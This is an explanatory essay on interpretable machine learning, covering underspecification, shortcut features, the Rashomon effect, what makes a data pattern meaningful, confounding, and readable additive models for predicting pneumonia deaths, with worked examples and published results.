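# Interpretable machine learning: finding meaningful patterns in data and using models safely

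## Why ask how a model works if it already predicts well?

In machine learning, people fit a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Many of the resulting models predict very well, yet nobody, including the people who built them, can say which regularities in the data they rely on. Interpretable machine learning deals with models people can read. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out what a model has learned and why it gives a particular output. According to Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), research on interpretability goes back at least to the early 1990s. The word still has no settled meaning. Lipton complains in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that machine learning conferences keep publishing papers that use it as if it had an agreed mathematical definition.

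Scientists want readable models because they hope to learn laws or mechanisms from them. People who use models in hospitals, banks or factories want them because they hope to find dangerous errors before anyone gets hurt. Both groups face the objection that if a model already predicts well, asking how it works may be mere curiosity.

### Training, testing and what a test score means

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be back within a month of going home. Its records hold one row per past patient. The columns that describe the patient (age, blood pressure, number of earlier stays) are the features, and the column that records whether the patient returned is the target. The hospital splits the rows at random into two parts. An algorithm uses one part, the training set, to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the outputs are close to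 the known targets. The hospital keeps the other part as a test set, because a model could do well on the training set by memorising it.

Such models are often scored by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who came back than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, halving every patient's predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

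D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set out what a test of this kind guarantees. Write P for the distribution that produced the training data, f for the model, and ℓ for a penalty on wrong predictions. Training looks for an f with a low average penalty,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with features X and target Y coming from P,

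and the test set estimates that same average on fresh cases from the same P. A good result therefore supports a promise about average performance on future data from P. It supports no promise about anything else. If the hospital buys a new scanner, changes its treatment rules or sells the model to a clinic abroad, the data in use come from some other distribution. This difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is distribution shift.

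### Why visible weights do not make a readable model

Some models are easy to read. Suppose the hospital's model is a weighted sum in which each earlier stay adds 0.5 to the risk score. A doctor can see that number, disagree with it and look for the reason.

A neural network consists of weights that anyone with the file can print out. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output goes to the units of the next layer, and so on through many layers. A unit may output zero for one patient and a large number for another, so the same weight can strongly affect one prediction and have no effect on the next. No single weight stands for anything a doctor would recognise. *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) calls the trained weight matrix "incomprehensible noise". Even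 a network with 109 million weights, which is small by current standards, would take about three and a half years to read aloud at one weight per second.

Simple formulas are not always easier to read than networks, though. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) recounts Lipton's criticism of the assumption that linear models are inherently readable and deep networks are not. A weighted sum over ten thousand features also has too many terms for anyone to hold in mind.

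### Readable by design, or explained after training

There are two ways to get an account of a model that a person can follow. The first is to restrict the model from the start to a form people can inspect, such as a short formula, a small decision tree, or an additive model, which predicts by adding up separate contributions from single features or pairs of features. The second is to train whatever model predicts best and then use another method to explain it, for example by fitting a simple model that imitates the original for cases similar to one patient's, or by highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most affected the output.

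Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, explain what is required to learn about the world from a model. A model that is readable by design must come close to the process that generated the data. If the true relation is a curve and the modeller fits a straight line, the coefficients are easy to read but wrong. When a network is explained after training, the network must come close to that process and the explanation must also come close to the network. This second approximation can add error, and Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, warns that explanations after training can be unreliable and that different methods can give different answers for the same model. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, also says that models readable by design offer stronger guarantees that the explanation matches what the model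 does, though some of them predict less well.

Readable models are sometimes less accurate than deep networks, but not always, and the size of the gap varies. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) reports a case in physics where deep learning brought only modest gains over readable models. It attributes this to the prior knowledge built into readable models, which lets them work with fewer labelled examples. Deep networks probably benefit more where labelled data are plentiful.

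### The argument from discovery

Mengaldo gives the scientific case for reading models in roughly these steps:

1. A model that predicts new cases accurately has captured regularities in the phenomenon.
2. Some of those regularities are unknown to people.
3. Someone can put them into a form that people can read.
4. Once they are readable, scientists can test them and join them to what they already know.

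Mengaldo's two examples are weather forecasting and protein folding, which involves predicting the shape a chain of amino acids folds into. Both fields have plenty of data and theory, and in both, learned models have sometimes outperformed methods built from theory. This suggests that the models have picked up something the theory lacks, though a learned model can also win by approximating known physics with less computation or in finer detail. When experts and a model rely on different things, he wants researchers to investigate the disagreement.

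The first step, that the model has learned something real and causal about the phenomenon, is the most open to doubt, and Mengaldo explicitly calls it an assumption. Any accurate model has captured some regularity, but it may not be the kind a scientist is looking for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that bears directly on this question in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

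Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on ten million sequences of positions. The network had 109 million weights. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. This should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's mechanics, since the force follows directly from the masses and the distance (F ∝ m₁m₂/r²), but the predicted forces were poor. To find the rule the network was following, they ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, on its force predictions. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each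 of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that had the true masses, velocities and positions as inputs.

So a network can predict almost perfectly without containing a usable law. This one might hold the law in some form that the retraining failed to bring out, since the test only examines how the network extends a small amount of new data. But a physicist has little use for a law that even the most direct attempt fails to elicit. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the reason for the failure as unclear. The result also covers only one architecture, and Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work by Lemos and others, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network after building Newton's laws of motion into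 its structure.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) conclude from such cases that reading a model tells you about the model and not about the world. The main obstacle, they argue, is that many accurate models contain no mechanism to find. Their second example is models of single cells, whose internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. They propose changing how models learn. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic in general, since their own survey also includes protein models in which researchers found well-known biological features such as binding sites. But their argument does mean that somebody has to show, case by case, that a model's accuracy depends on the structure of interest.

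Allen and colleagues consider discoveries much harder to validate than predictions, because a test set contains the right answers for predictions but not for explanations. One check they suggest is to fit several different families of model and see whether they all produce the same finding. This guards against the quirks of a single method, but not against a flaw in the data that every method picks up.

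### The argument from safety

The safety case starts from a limit on testing. If two features go together in every record a hospital has, no test on those records can reveal which of them a model uses. Call the features x₁ and x₂ and suppose they have been equal for every patient so far. Then every model of the form

f = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

makes identical predictions on the training set and the test set, whatever the value of a. All these models get the same score. Now something changes and the features come apart. The prediction becomes x₂ + a(x₁ − x₂), which depends entirely on the number that testing could not determine. Anyone who can read the formula sees a immediately.

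D'Amour and colleagues recount a real case in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that fails elsewhere. A test set from the same clinic contains the same ink, so a model that relies on it can still score well.

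Their own experiments show that the problem can occur without an obvious flaw in the data. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. The networks shared the same data and design and differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. The networks performed similarly on the standard test set of 3,712 examples. Their AUCs varied more on 287 examples from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller sample does not readily explain the difference in spread (p = 0.007).

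In a second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of BERT, a Google language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed widely in how strongly they linked professions with gender. The correlation between a version's gender associations and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a version's accuracy was a poor guide to where it fell in that range. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the same point formally, that training and validating a model on data from one distribution does not determine how it will perform on any other.

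This is strong evidence that ordinary testing is not enough. It is weaker evidence for reading models, because D'Amour and colleagues found the differences through more demanding tests, not by reading the models. Their method, which they call stress testing, evaluates a model on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, such as pictures from another camera. A stress test works when somebody has thought of the problem beforehand. Reading a model could in principle reveal problems that nobody thought of, as happened when doctors saw that a model of pneumonia deaths counted asthma as a sign of low risk. But the reader still has to recognise the pattern as a problem, which takes knowledge of the subject as well as a legible model.

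Before deep learning became common, engineers in automation and control had already said that they needed to know how a model extrapolates, because a controller must behave correctly for every possible combination of inputs, including those absent from the data. One of their solutions was to build a classifier from many submodels, each with so few inputs that an expert could check it completely.

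In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that safety and scientific understanding both call for interpretability because the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. No one can list every scenario in which a self-driving car might fail, so no score fully measures its safety. Scientists can't state exactly what counts as knowledge either, so the best they can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in a missile's estimated position and reason with it, but they can't do the same for a consideration missing from the problem statement. On this account, explanations are unnecessary where mistakes do little harm or where long use has shown that a system works. Their examples include postal code sorting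 and aircraft collision avoidance.

### The case for prediction alone

The opposing view, that accurate prediction is enough, has a long history in statistics. In 2001 Leo Breiman described two cultures in the field, one that requires a transparent model to count something as known, and one that judges a model by its predictive accuracy. *From inference to prediction* (2026) uses his distinction to describe how machine learning is changing science as a whole. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is the best example of the second culture. A biologist can use it to get a protein's shape and check the result in the laboratory without needing to know which regularities the network used.

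The other main support comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although the reason it works is still uncertain. The prescriptions were justified because patients got better. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in the hope of preventing the disease, but they developed more cancer than the comparison group and more of them died. If an opaque diagnostic model is more accurate than a readable one, anyone who chooses the readable one has to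 justify the additional diagnoses it misses.

A readable model may even mislead people in a way an opaque one does not. Someone who sees that a feature lowers predicted risk may assume the feature causes the lower risk and try to act on it, when the model has only learned an association.

Maya Krishnan criticises the concept of interpretability itself. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises her paper as arguing that people who demand interpretability rarely say whether the prediction, the inner workings or the justification should be understandable. An account of the inner workings may also be the wrong kind of explanation, since someone who asks a colleague for the reasons behind an answer does not want to hear which neurons fired. Because people value interpretability as a means to fairness, reliability or trust, Krishnan suggests that they pursue those goals directly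 and stay open to different tools. She does not recommend abandoning the concept.

This is a good argument against demanding explanations everywhere, but a drug trial is a stricter test than most models face. In a randomised trial, some patients get the drug and others don't, so the trial measures what happens when doctors use it. A test set only measures whether a model's outputs match old records. Careful defenders of opaque models in medicine accept this. They want regulators to limit each model to the tasks on which it has been shown to work, and they want trials against standard care before deployment and audits afterwards. Few people would object to a model that had passed all that, but those who claim that prediction is enough usually cite accuracy figures from much less demanding tests. Benefit to patients also depends on what doctors do with a model's output, and a doctor may make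 better use of a slightly worse prediction that comes with reasons.

### What each side would have to show

To make a discovery by interpreting a model, researchers would have to find a regularity that nobody knew, show that they got it from the model, and confirm it with evidence not used in training. Rediscovering a known law shows that a method can work, but it adds nothing to physics. Researchers would also have to show that interpreting the model contributed to the discovery, since an opaque model's predictions alone can lead them to a promising molecule or material.

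To argue for readable models on safety grounds, advocates would have to compare inspecting a model with testing it well. They would have to show that people who inspect a model find faults that thorough stress tests miss, that these people do not accept faults because the explanation looks sensible, and that correcting the model improves its performance in use by more than any accuracy lost in making it readable.

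People who think accurate prediction is enough would also have to show that their tests cover the conditions in which people will use the model, including conditions that change after approval, and that monitoring catches the remaining failures before they do much harm. In science, their position is secure when researchers want only the prediction itself, such as the shape of a protein. But when researchers want a law that applies to new problems, a model that no one can interpret would have to apply to new problems in the same way, and the orbit predictor built by Vafa and colleagues did not.

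## What makes a pattern in data meaningful?

The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits learned a regularity that a physicist could not use. A pattern is meaningful if it holds beyond the sample, is not an artefact of data collection, and supports its intended use. Many patterns meet only some of these conditions.

### A shorter description

The least demanding test comes from philosophy. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) presents six pictures of 900 dots each, all made by the same program. The program printed rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so that black bars appear. It also changed some dots at random, from about 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the worst, where no one can see any bars.

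Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if every dot is listed. If the picture has bars, it takes fewer bits to send the rule for the bars and then the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has come up with that description. He builds on Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if nothing shorter than the series itself will reproduce it.

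Statisticians use the same idea to choose between models, under the name minimum description length. They look for the model M with the smallest value of

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits and L(D | M) is the length of the data for someone who already has the model. In Dennett's pictures, M is the rule for the bars. If each dot has a chance p of being wrong, the exceptions take about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This comes to 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10%, 730 at 25% and the full 900 at 50%, at which point the rule is dead weight. The formula also guards against memorising. A model that stores every training case reduces the second term to zero, but then the first term is as long as the data.

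Many patterns that compress data are not meaningful, though. Surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions shortens the description of the diagnoses just as a real sign of cancer would. According to McAllister, a philosopher of science, Dennett also wanted real patterns to be projectable, meaning they should hold for cases nobody has examined yet.

### New data

Suppose researchers measure 1,000 features in a group of patients, none of which is related to the disease. They test each feature at the 5% level, so each has a 1 in 20 chance of passing. About 50 will pass (1,000 × 0.05), though the number will usually fall anywhere between 36 and 64. Each one looks like a finding, and somebody can probably think of a reason for it. If the researchers then test those 50 in a second, independent sample, only two or three will pass again, on average (50 × 0.05 = 2.5).

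Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 features do matter, and that the test detects a real effect 80% of the time. After the first sample, the researchers have eight real features and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of their findings are true. After the second, they have about six real features and two or three false ones, so 72% are true, but they have missed three or four of the ten real features.

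Minimum description length would also have rejected most of the false patterns, because it takes about 10 bits to specify one of the 1,000 features. A feature that only just passes the 5% test saves about 3 bits in describing who is ill.

The second sample has to be separate from the data used to choose the features. If the researchers pick their 50 features using all the patients and then split the patients into two groups, features that are only noise will tend to look meaningful in both groups.

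The same danger exists when researchers look for groups instead of features. K-means, a common method for sorting data into clusters, always finds as many clusters as the user asks for, whether or not the data contain any. As a check, Allen and colleagues clustered 70% of a data set and trained a classifier to recognise the clusters. Then they clustered the other 30% from scratch and compared the new clusters with the classifier's labels for the same data, on a scale where perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores about 0. For 841 book chapters by four authors, described by how often 69 common words occur, the score was 0.96. For gene activity in 761 patients with five types of tumour, it was 0.71, because the method had trouble telling two of the clusters apart.

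A random split does not guard against distribution shift, so *Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) recommends test data from different conditions when people plan to use a result elsewhere. For example, a biologist may want to apply a model to new cell lines, or a social scientist may want to apply one to another city.

### Reasonable changes in the analysis

Two competent analysts with the same data will clean it differently, choose different algorithms and perhaps measure different things to answer the same question. If their conclusions differ as a result, neither has learned much about the world. Yu and Kumbier built a framework to address this problem, based on the principles of predictability, computability and stability.

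Predictability means that a model has to predict data that played no part in fitting it. Computability means that people can actually carry out the analysis. A biologist with p regulatory factors faces on the order of pˢ possible interactions among s of them, so she cannot search them all and should explain which ones she left out. Stability means that a finding survives when someone makes other choices that are just as defensible. To measure it, an analyst goes through four steps:

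1. State the finding of interest, T, and list the alternative versions of the data, D, and the alternative models, λ, with a justification for each.
2. Throw out the models that predict badly.
3. Recompute T(D, λ) for every combination that is left.
4. Report the spread, for example from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

Suppose a model predicts that an investment will return 10%. An investor would want to know whether similar investments returned between 8% and 12% or between −20% and 40%. An ordinary confidence interval only accounts for chance in drawing the sample, whereas Yu and Kumbier's interval also accounts for the analyst's own choices. But it depends entirely on the list of alternatives, and an analyst who lists three nearly identical models can make almost anything look stable. Yu and Kumbier accept that the list is a matter of judgement, so they want the reasons for it published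 so that other people can challenge them. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) updates the framework and extends the checks to charts, since a conclusion may depend on how someone chose to plot the data.

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) made small random changes to tabular data and to the algorithms, then compared the effects on predictions and interpretations. Interpretations from popular methods were often unstable, and notably less stable than the predictions. The study also found no association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its interpretations, so high accuracy on test data is no reason to trust a list of important features.

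Stability is an imperfect test of whether a pattern is meaningful. An artefact that runs through all the records, like the surgical ink, is stable. A real effect can also look unstable because of the method used to find it. Allen and colleagues give the example of the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group. If two genes rise and fall together, the lasso may choose one of them in half the resampled data sets and the other in the rest. An analyst who accepts only features that appear in 80% of the data sets will then discard both, even if both matter. Allen and colleagues describe stability as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable discovery, but their example suggests that "necessary" is a little too strong, at least when the analyst uses only one method.

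### Many good models, many accounts

Much of this instability arises because many models often predict about equally well while relying on different features of the data. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same events.

Breiman's simplest example is a search for the best linear equation using five of 30 variables. Of the roughly 140,000 candidates, many usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He gives three illustrative equations that are this close. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another, so a scientist would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which variables matter. The same thing happens with more flexible models. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different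 decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on a simple problem with three input variables, using different random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen class that perform about as well as the best one. With R(f) for the average penalty of a model f, as before, the set contains every f with

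R(f) ≤ R(best) + ε,

where ε is the loss of accuracy that people are prepared to ignore. Two features that have always been equal are an extreme case, because then even ε = 0 leaves infinitely many models. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, considers the effect a central challenge for anyone who wants to bring the aims of traditional statistical modelling into machine learning.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) attributes the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform about equally well, to noise. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models do worse on new data, so analysts switch to simpler classes of model, where a larger fraction of the models perform about equally well. She also argues that a large Rashomon set, the set of these similarly good models, probably includes simple ones. If every curve close to a good complicated curve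 is also good, some of those nearby curves will be smoother. This would explain why simple models so often match complicated ones on noisy tables of data. Rudin does not extend the argument to problems like image recognition, where the picture almost entirely determines the answer.

Having many good models to choose from makes it easier to find an accurate one that people can read. But that model may not reveal the truth, because other readable models may be equally accurate and incompatible with it. Breiman's remedy was to average many good models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that there may be many good averages too. It proposes studying how important a variable is across the whole set of good models. If a variable is important in all of them, no model of that class can predict as well without it. If its importance ranges from nothing to a great deal, the data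 do not establish whether it matters. This approach has become more practical since Breiman wrote because, according to Rudin, computers can now find all the good small decision trees for a given data set.

### Confounding

A variable might have no effect on the outcome even if every good model relied on it. Rudin advises against using any single model, simple or not, to investigate causes. The main problem is confounding, in which two things are associated because a third affects both.

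Imagine 2,000 patients with the same disease. Half have a mild case, and 5% of them die. The other half have a severe case, and 20% of them die. Doctors believe in a drug that has no effect, and they give it mostly to the patients they worry about.

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 200 patients, 10 deaths (5%) | 800 patients, 40 deaths (5%) |
| Severe cases | 800 patients, 160 deaths (20%) | 200 patients, 40 deaths (20%) |
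| All cases | 1,000 patients, 170 deaths (17%) | 1,000 patients, 80 deaths (8%) |

Patients who take a drug may die at more than twice the rate of other patients because doctors give it to sicker people. This pattern can shorten the description of the data, recur in next year's patients, and persist after resampling or a change of algorithm. If the records don't include severity, an accurate model may well rely on the pattern. It disappears when researchers compare equally ill patients, but they can do this only if someone recorded how ill the patients were. Otherwise, they can calculate how strongly a hidden factor would have to affect both treatment and death to explain the association, and then debate whether such a factor is plausible.

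### Intervention

What doctors usually want to know is what would happen if they changed the treatment. In the usual notation, P(death | drug) is the death rate among people who happened to get the drug, here 17%, and P(death | do(drug)) is the rate if doctors gave it to everyone. If severity is the only confounder, one can calculate the second from the table by averaging over mild and severe cases in their true proportions:

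P(death | do(drug)) = 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

The same calculation also gives 12.5% if nobody receives the drug, so the drug has no effect. A randomised trial would give this answer even if nobody recorded severity, because random assignment would put roughly equal numbers of severe cases in each group.

Yu and Kumbier write that causal relationships are generally predictable and stable across many conditions, but that a relationship can be predictable and stable without being causal. They therefore use stability to decide which experiments are worth doing, not to replace them. Their main evidence is from biology, where 80% of the pairwise interactions found by their group's method, iterative random forests, already had support from physical experiments in the literature. This is encouraging, but earlier experimenters had probably concentrated on the best-known molecules, and without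 the same figure for a simpler method it is hard to know how much stability contributed to the result.

### Mechanism, and the dispute over short equations

Fitting a known mechanism, or giving scientists good reason to revise one, also counts in a pattern's favour. A mechanism helps people judge where else the pattern will hold, because they can check whether the mechanism's parts are present there. But doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, so a known mechanism can't be a strict requirement. This test is also the easiest to fake, since people can invent a mechanism for nearly anything, including the 50 noise features.

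Physicists and engineers often hope to learn a mechanism from a short equation. In equation discovery, a researcher chooses a library of candidate terms, and an algorithm searches for a few that together fit the data. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) reviewed how 16 works on equation discovery and symbolic regression used the word "interpretable". In all 16, it at least partly meant sparsity, that is, a compact expression made of familiar functions. In eight, it also meant that a reader can see how the equation behaves over a wide range of inputs. Only two included the physical meaning of the equation's terms.

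Rowan and Doostan think that this emphasis is a mistake. They ask the reader to imagine a beam fixed at one end, with a force F on the other, and a regression that gives the displacement of the free end as

u = λ₁F − λ₂F².

Because she already knows the mechanics, an engineer will recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening that occurs when the beam bends far. If F is hours of study and u is a test result, the equation is just as short, but nobody can say what mechanism its terms stand for.

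Their next example is an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a moving fluid. It has familiar terms for flow, diffusion and reaction, plus a previously unknown term in |∂c/∂x|·c. They say the new term has no interpretation, even if the equation predicts well. But they consider a long formula full of logarithms and exponentials interpretable when it gives the energy stored in a stretched material, because specialists know what stored energy is. They also point to Kepler, whose laws of planetary motion were short and accurate. He did not know why the laws held, and Newton derived them from his mechanics and the law of gravity about 70 years later.

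So Rowan and Doostan instead define a learned model as interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies an empirical part of a model they can derive, such as a measured relation between force and stretching. What counts as basic depends on the field. By this definition, the basic principles themselves are not interpretable, because there is nothing deeper to derive them from. Scientists also can't interpret a finding for which they have no relevant prior knowledge, which is why Rowan and Doostan doubt that a discovery can be both novel and interpretable.

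A short equation is not an explanation. The Rashomon effect supports this, since Breiman's three equations are all short and cannot all be right about which variables matter. Preferring short equations also assumes that only a few factors determine the outcome. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) recommends sparsity when the analyst believes only a few signals are at work, in which case it can improve both accuracy and insight. If an outcome depends on hundreds of small influences, a five-term model is wrong, even though it is easy to read.

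In the ordinary sense of the word, Kepler's laws were already interpretable in his lifetime, because an astronomer could calculate a planet's position and follow every step. But Kepler had no explanation for the planets' motion, and Rowan and Doostan reserve the word "interpretable" for explanations of that kind. Oddly, their definition makes even a large neural network interpretable if it outputs stored energy. This doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether the network will go wrong when the material stretches further than it did in the training data.

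The best reply to Rowan and Doostan's doubt about novelty is that people can interpret a discovery after making it. Kepler's laws were new when he found them and became interpretable, in Rowan and Doostan's sense, when Newton derived them. Rowan and Doostan more or less concede this. They think short equations are worth having because somebody may one day derive them, while there is little hope of deriving the long chain of functions inside a neural network. A finding can also be new without being fundamental, because known principles have consequences that nobody has worked out. Even the unfamiliar term in the fluid equation is partly understandable. If its coefficient is positive, it removes the substance fastest where the concentration is high and changes steeply, and it does nothing where the concentration is uniform. A chemist could plan an experiment from this without knowing the mechanism.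 So the doubt is justified for new basic principles at the moment of discovery, and much less so for the rest of science.

### What the pattern is for

Rowan and Doostan want explanations from a pattern, but other people want other things. Two of Dennett's pictures have 25% noise, with different dots out of place. Someone who only cares about the bars can treat them as the same picture, but a technician looking for a printer fault cares about the dots that the first person ignores. Allen and colleagues likewise describe interpretations as specific to a field, a problem and an audience. Meaning is still not a matter of taste, because once someone has said what they want to do, it is a factual question whether the pattern will support it.

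In the drug example, the association between the drug and death is true. A hospital manager could use it to estimate how many intensive care beds she will need, because patients on the drug are sicker on average and she doesn't need to know why. But a doctor would be misusing the association if he stopped prescribing the drug in the hope of saving lives, and he would be doing harm if the drug had helped the severe cases a little. The low risk that a model assigned to pneumonia patients with asthma could be misused in the same way.

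The manager's forecast can also fail, because it depends on doctors continuing to give the drug mainly to severe cases. If they followed a new guideline and gave it to everyone, the death rate among patients on the drug would fall from 17% to 12.5%, even though neither the drug nor the disease had changed.

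## What can be learned from a model that is readable by design?

Doctors could read a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so they noticed that it counted asthma as a sign of low risk. Several institutions were working together on these predictions in the mid-1990s so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Home treatment saves money and is safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system.

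Neural networks gave the best predictions. On one of the project's datasets, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. The researchers also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It predicted less well than the networks, but anyone could read its rules. One rule was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

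The rule accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had kept them alive.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers then gave up the networks. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially intensive care, for example, and a network that had learned this pattern would recommend sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic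 regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern as well, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

The networks very likely contained the asthma pattern, but nobody showed that they did. Once the readable rules gave reason to suspect this, researchers could have checked with a simple stress test, changing a patient's asthma entry from no to yes and seeing whether the predicted risk fell.

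### A prediction as a sum of graphs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. It is an additive model with pairs, and it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is the probability that the patient dies. The left side is the log odds, which is zero when death and survival are equally likely and negative when survival is more likely. The baseline β₀ is the same for everybody. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one feature, such as age, adds to the log odds or takes away from them. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and people can look at it as a map with one feature on each axis and colours for the size of the contribution.

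Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs and only straight lines. A straight line can't represent danger at both ends of a scale, as with body temperature, where both chills and high fever are bad signs. A curve can, but adding up curves for single features can't represent interactions between them. Suppose two conditions each raise the log odds by 1 on their own but cancel out in a patient who has both. A model that only adds up single features would raise that patient's log odds by 2, when the correct change is 0. A pair term can correct this by adding −2.

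The algorithm builds the model in four steps:

1. It fits the curves for single features. It goes round the features in turn, each time adding a small correction that depends on that feature alone.
2. It freezes these curves and computes the residuals, the differences between the curves' predictions and what happened to the patients.
3. It ranks all possible pairs by how well each would account for the residuals. With 46 features there are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs.
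4. It fits the best few pairs to the residuals. Cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back part of the training data as a trial test set, determines how many pairs to keep. For pneumonia it was ten.

The order of the steps matters to anyone interpreting the model. The algorithm fits the single-feature curves first, so the map for a pair of features contains only what those curves failed to explain. If it fitted everything at once, it could move part of the effect of age from the age curve into a map of age and cancer without changing any prediction.

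The algorithm also centres each graph by subtracting its average over the training patients and adding that average to the baseline. Zero on the graph then means an average contribution. Deleting a centred graph leaves the average log odds over these patients unchanged, and the model does not start to predict too many or too few deaths overall. Caruana and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 100 resampled versions of the training data and averaged the results. The spread among the versions gave them rough error bars for every curve. Microsoft researchers now distribute an open-source version of the method called the explainable boosting machine, or EBM.

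### Reading the pneumonia model

The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The 46 features ranged from age and medical history to blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The table gives the AUCs from this study and from a second, much larger one of patients who return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and boosted trees both combine too many decision trees for anyone to follow.

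| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On pneumonia, the additive model with pairs did best. Its AUC was about 0.012 higher than the random forest's, which means that it correctly ranked about 12 more of every thousand random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. This lead is small, and the test set contains only about 470 deaths, so chance alone could easily shift any one model's AUC by 0.01. The differences between models are less uncertain, because all the models were tested on the same patients. The safer conclusion is that the readable model was no worse than the others, rather than that it was better. The comparison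 did not include neural networks, but in the 1990s one beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these same patients, which would put it roughly level with the additive model.

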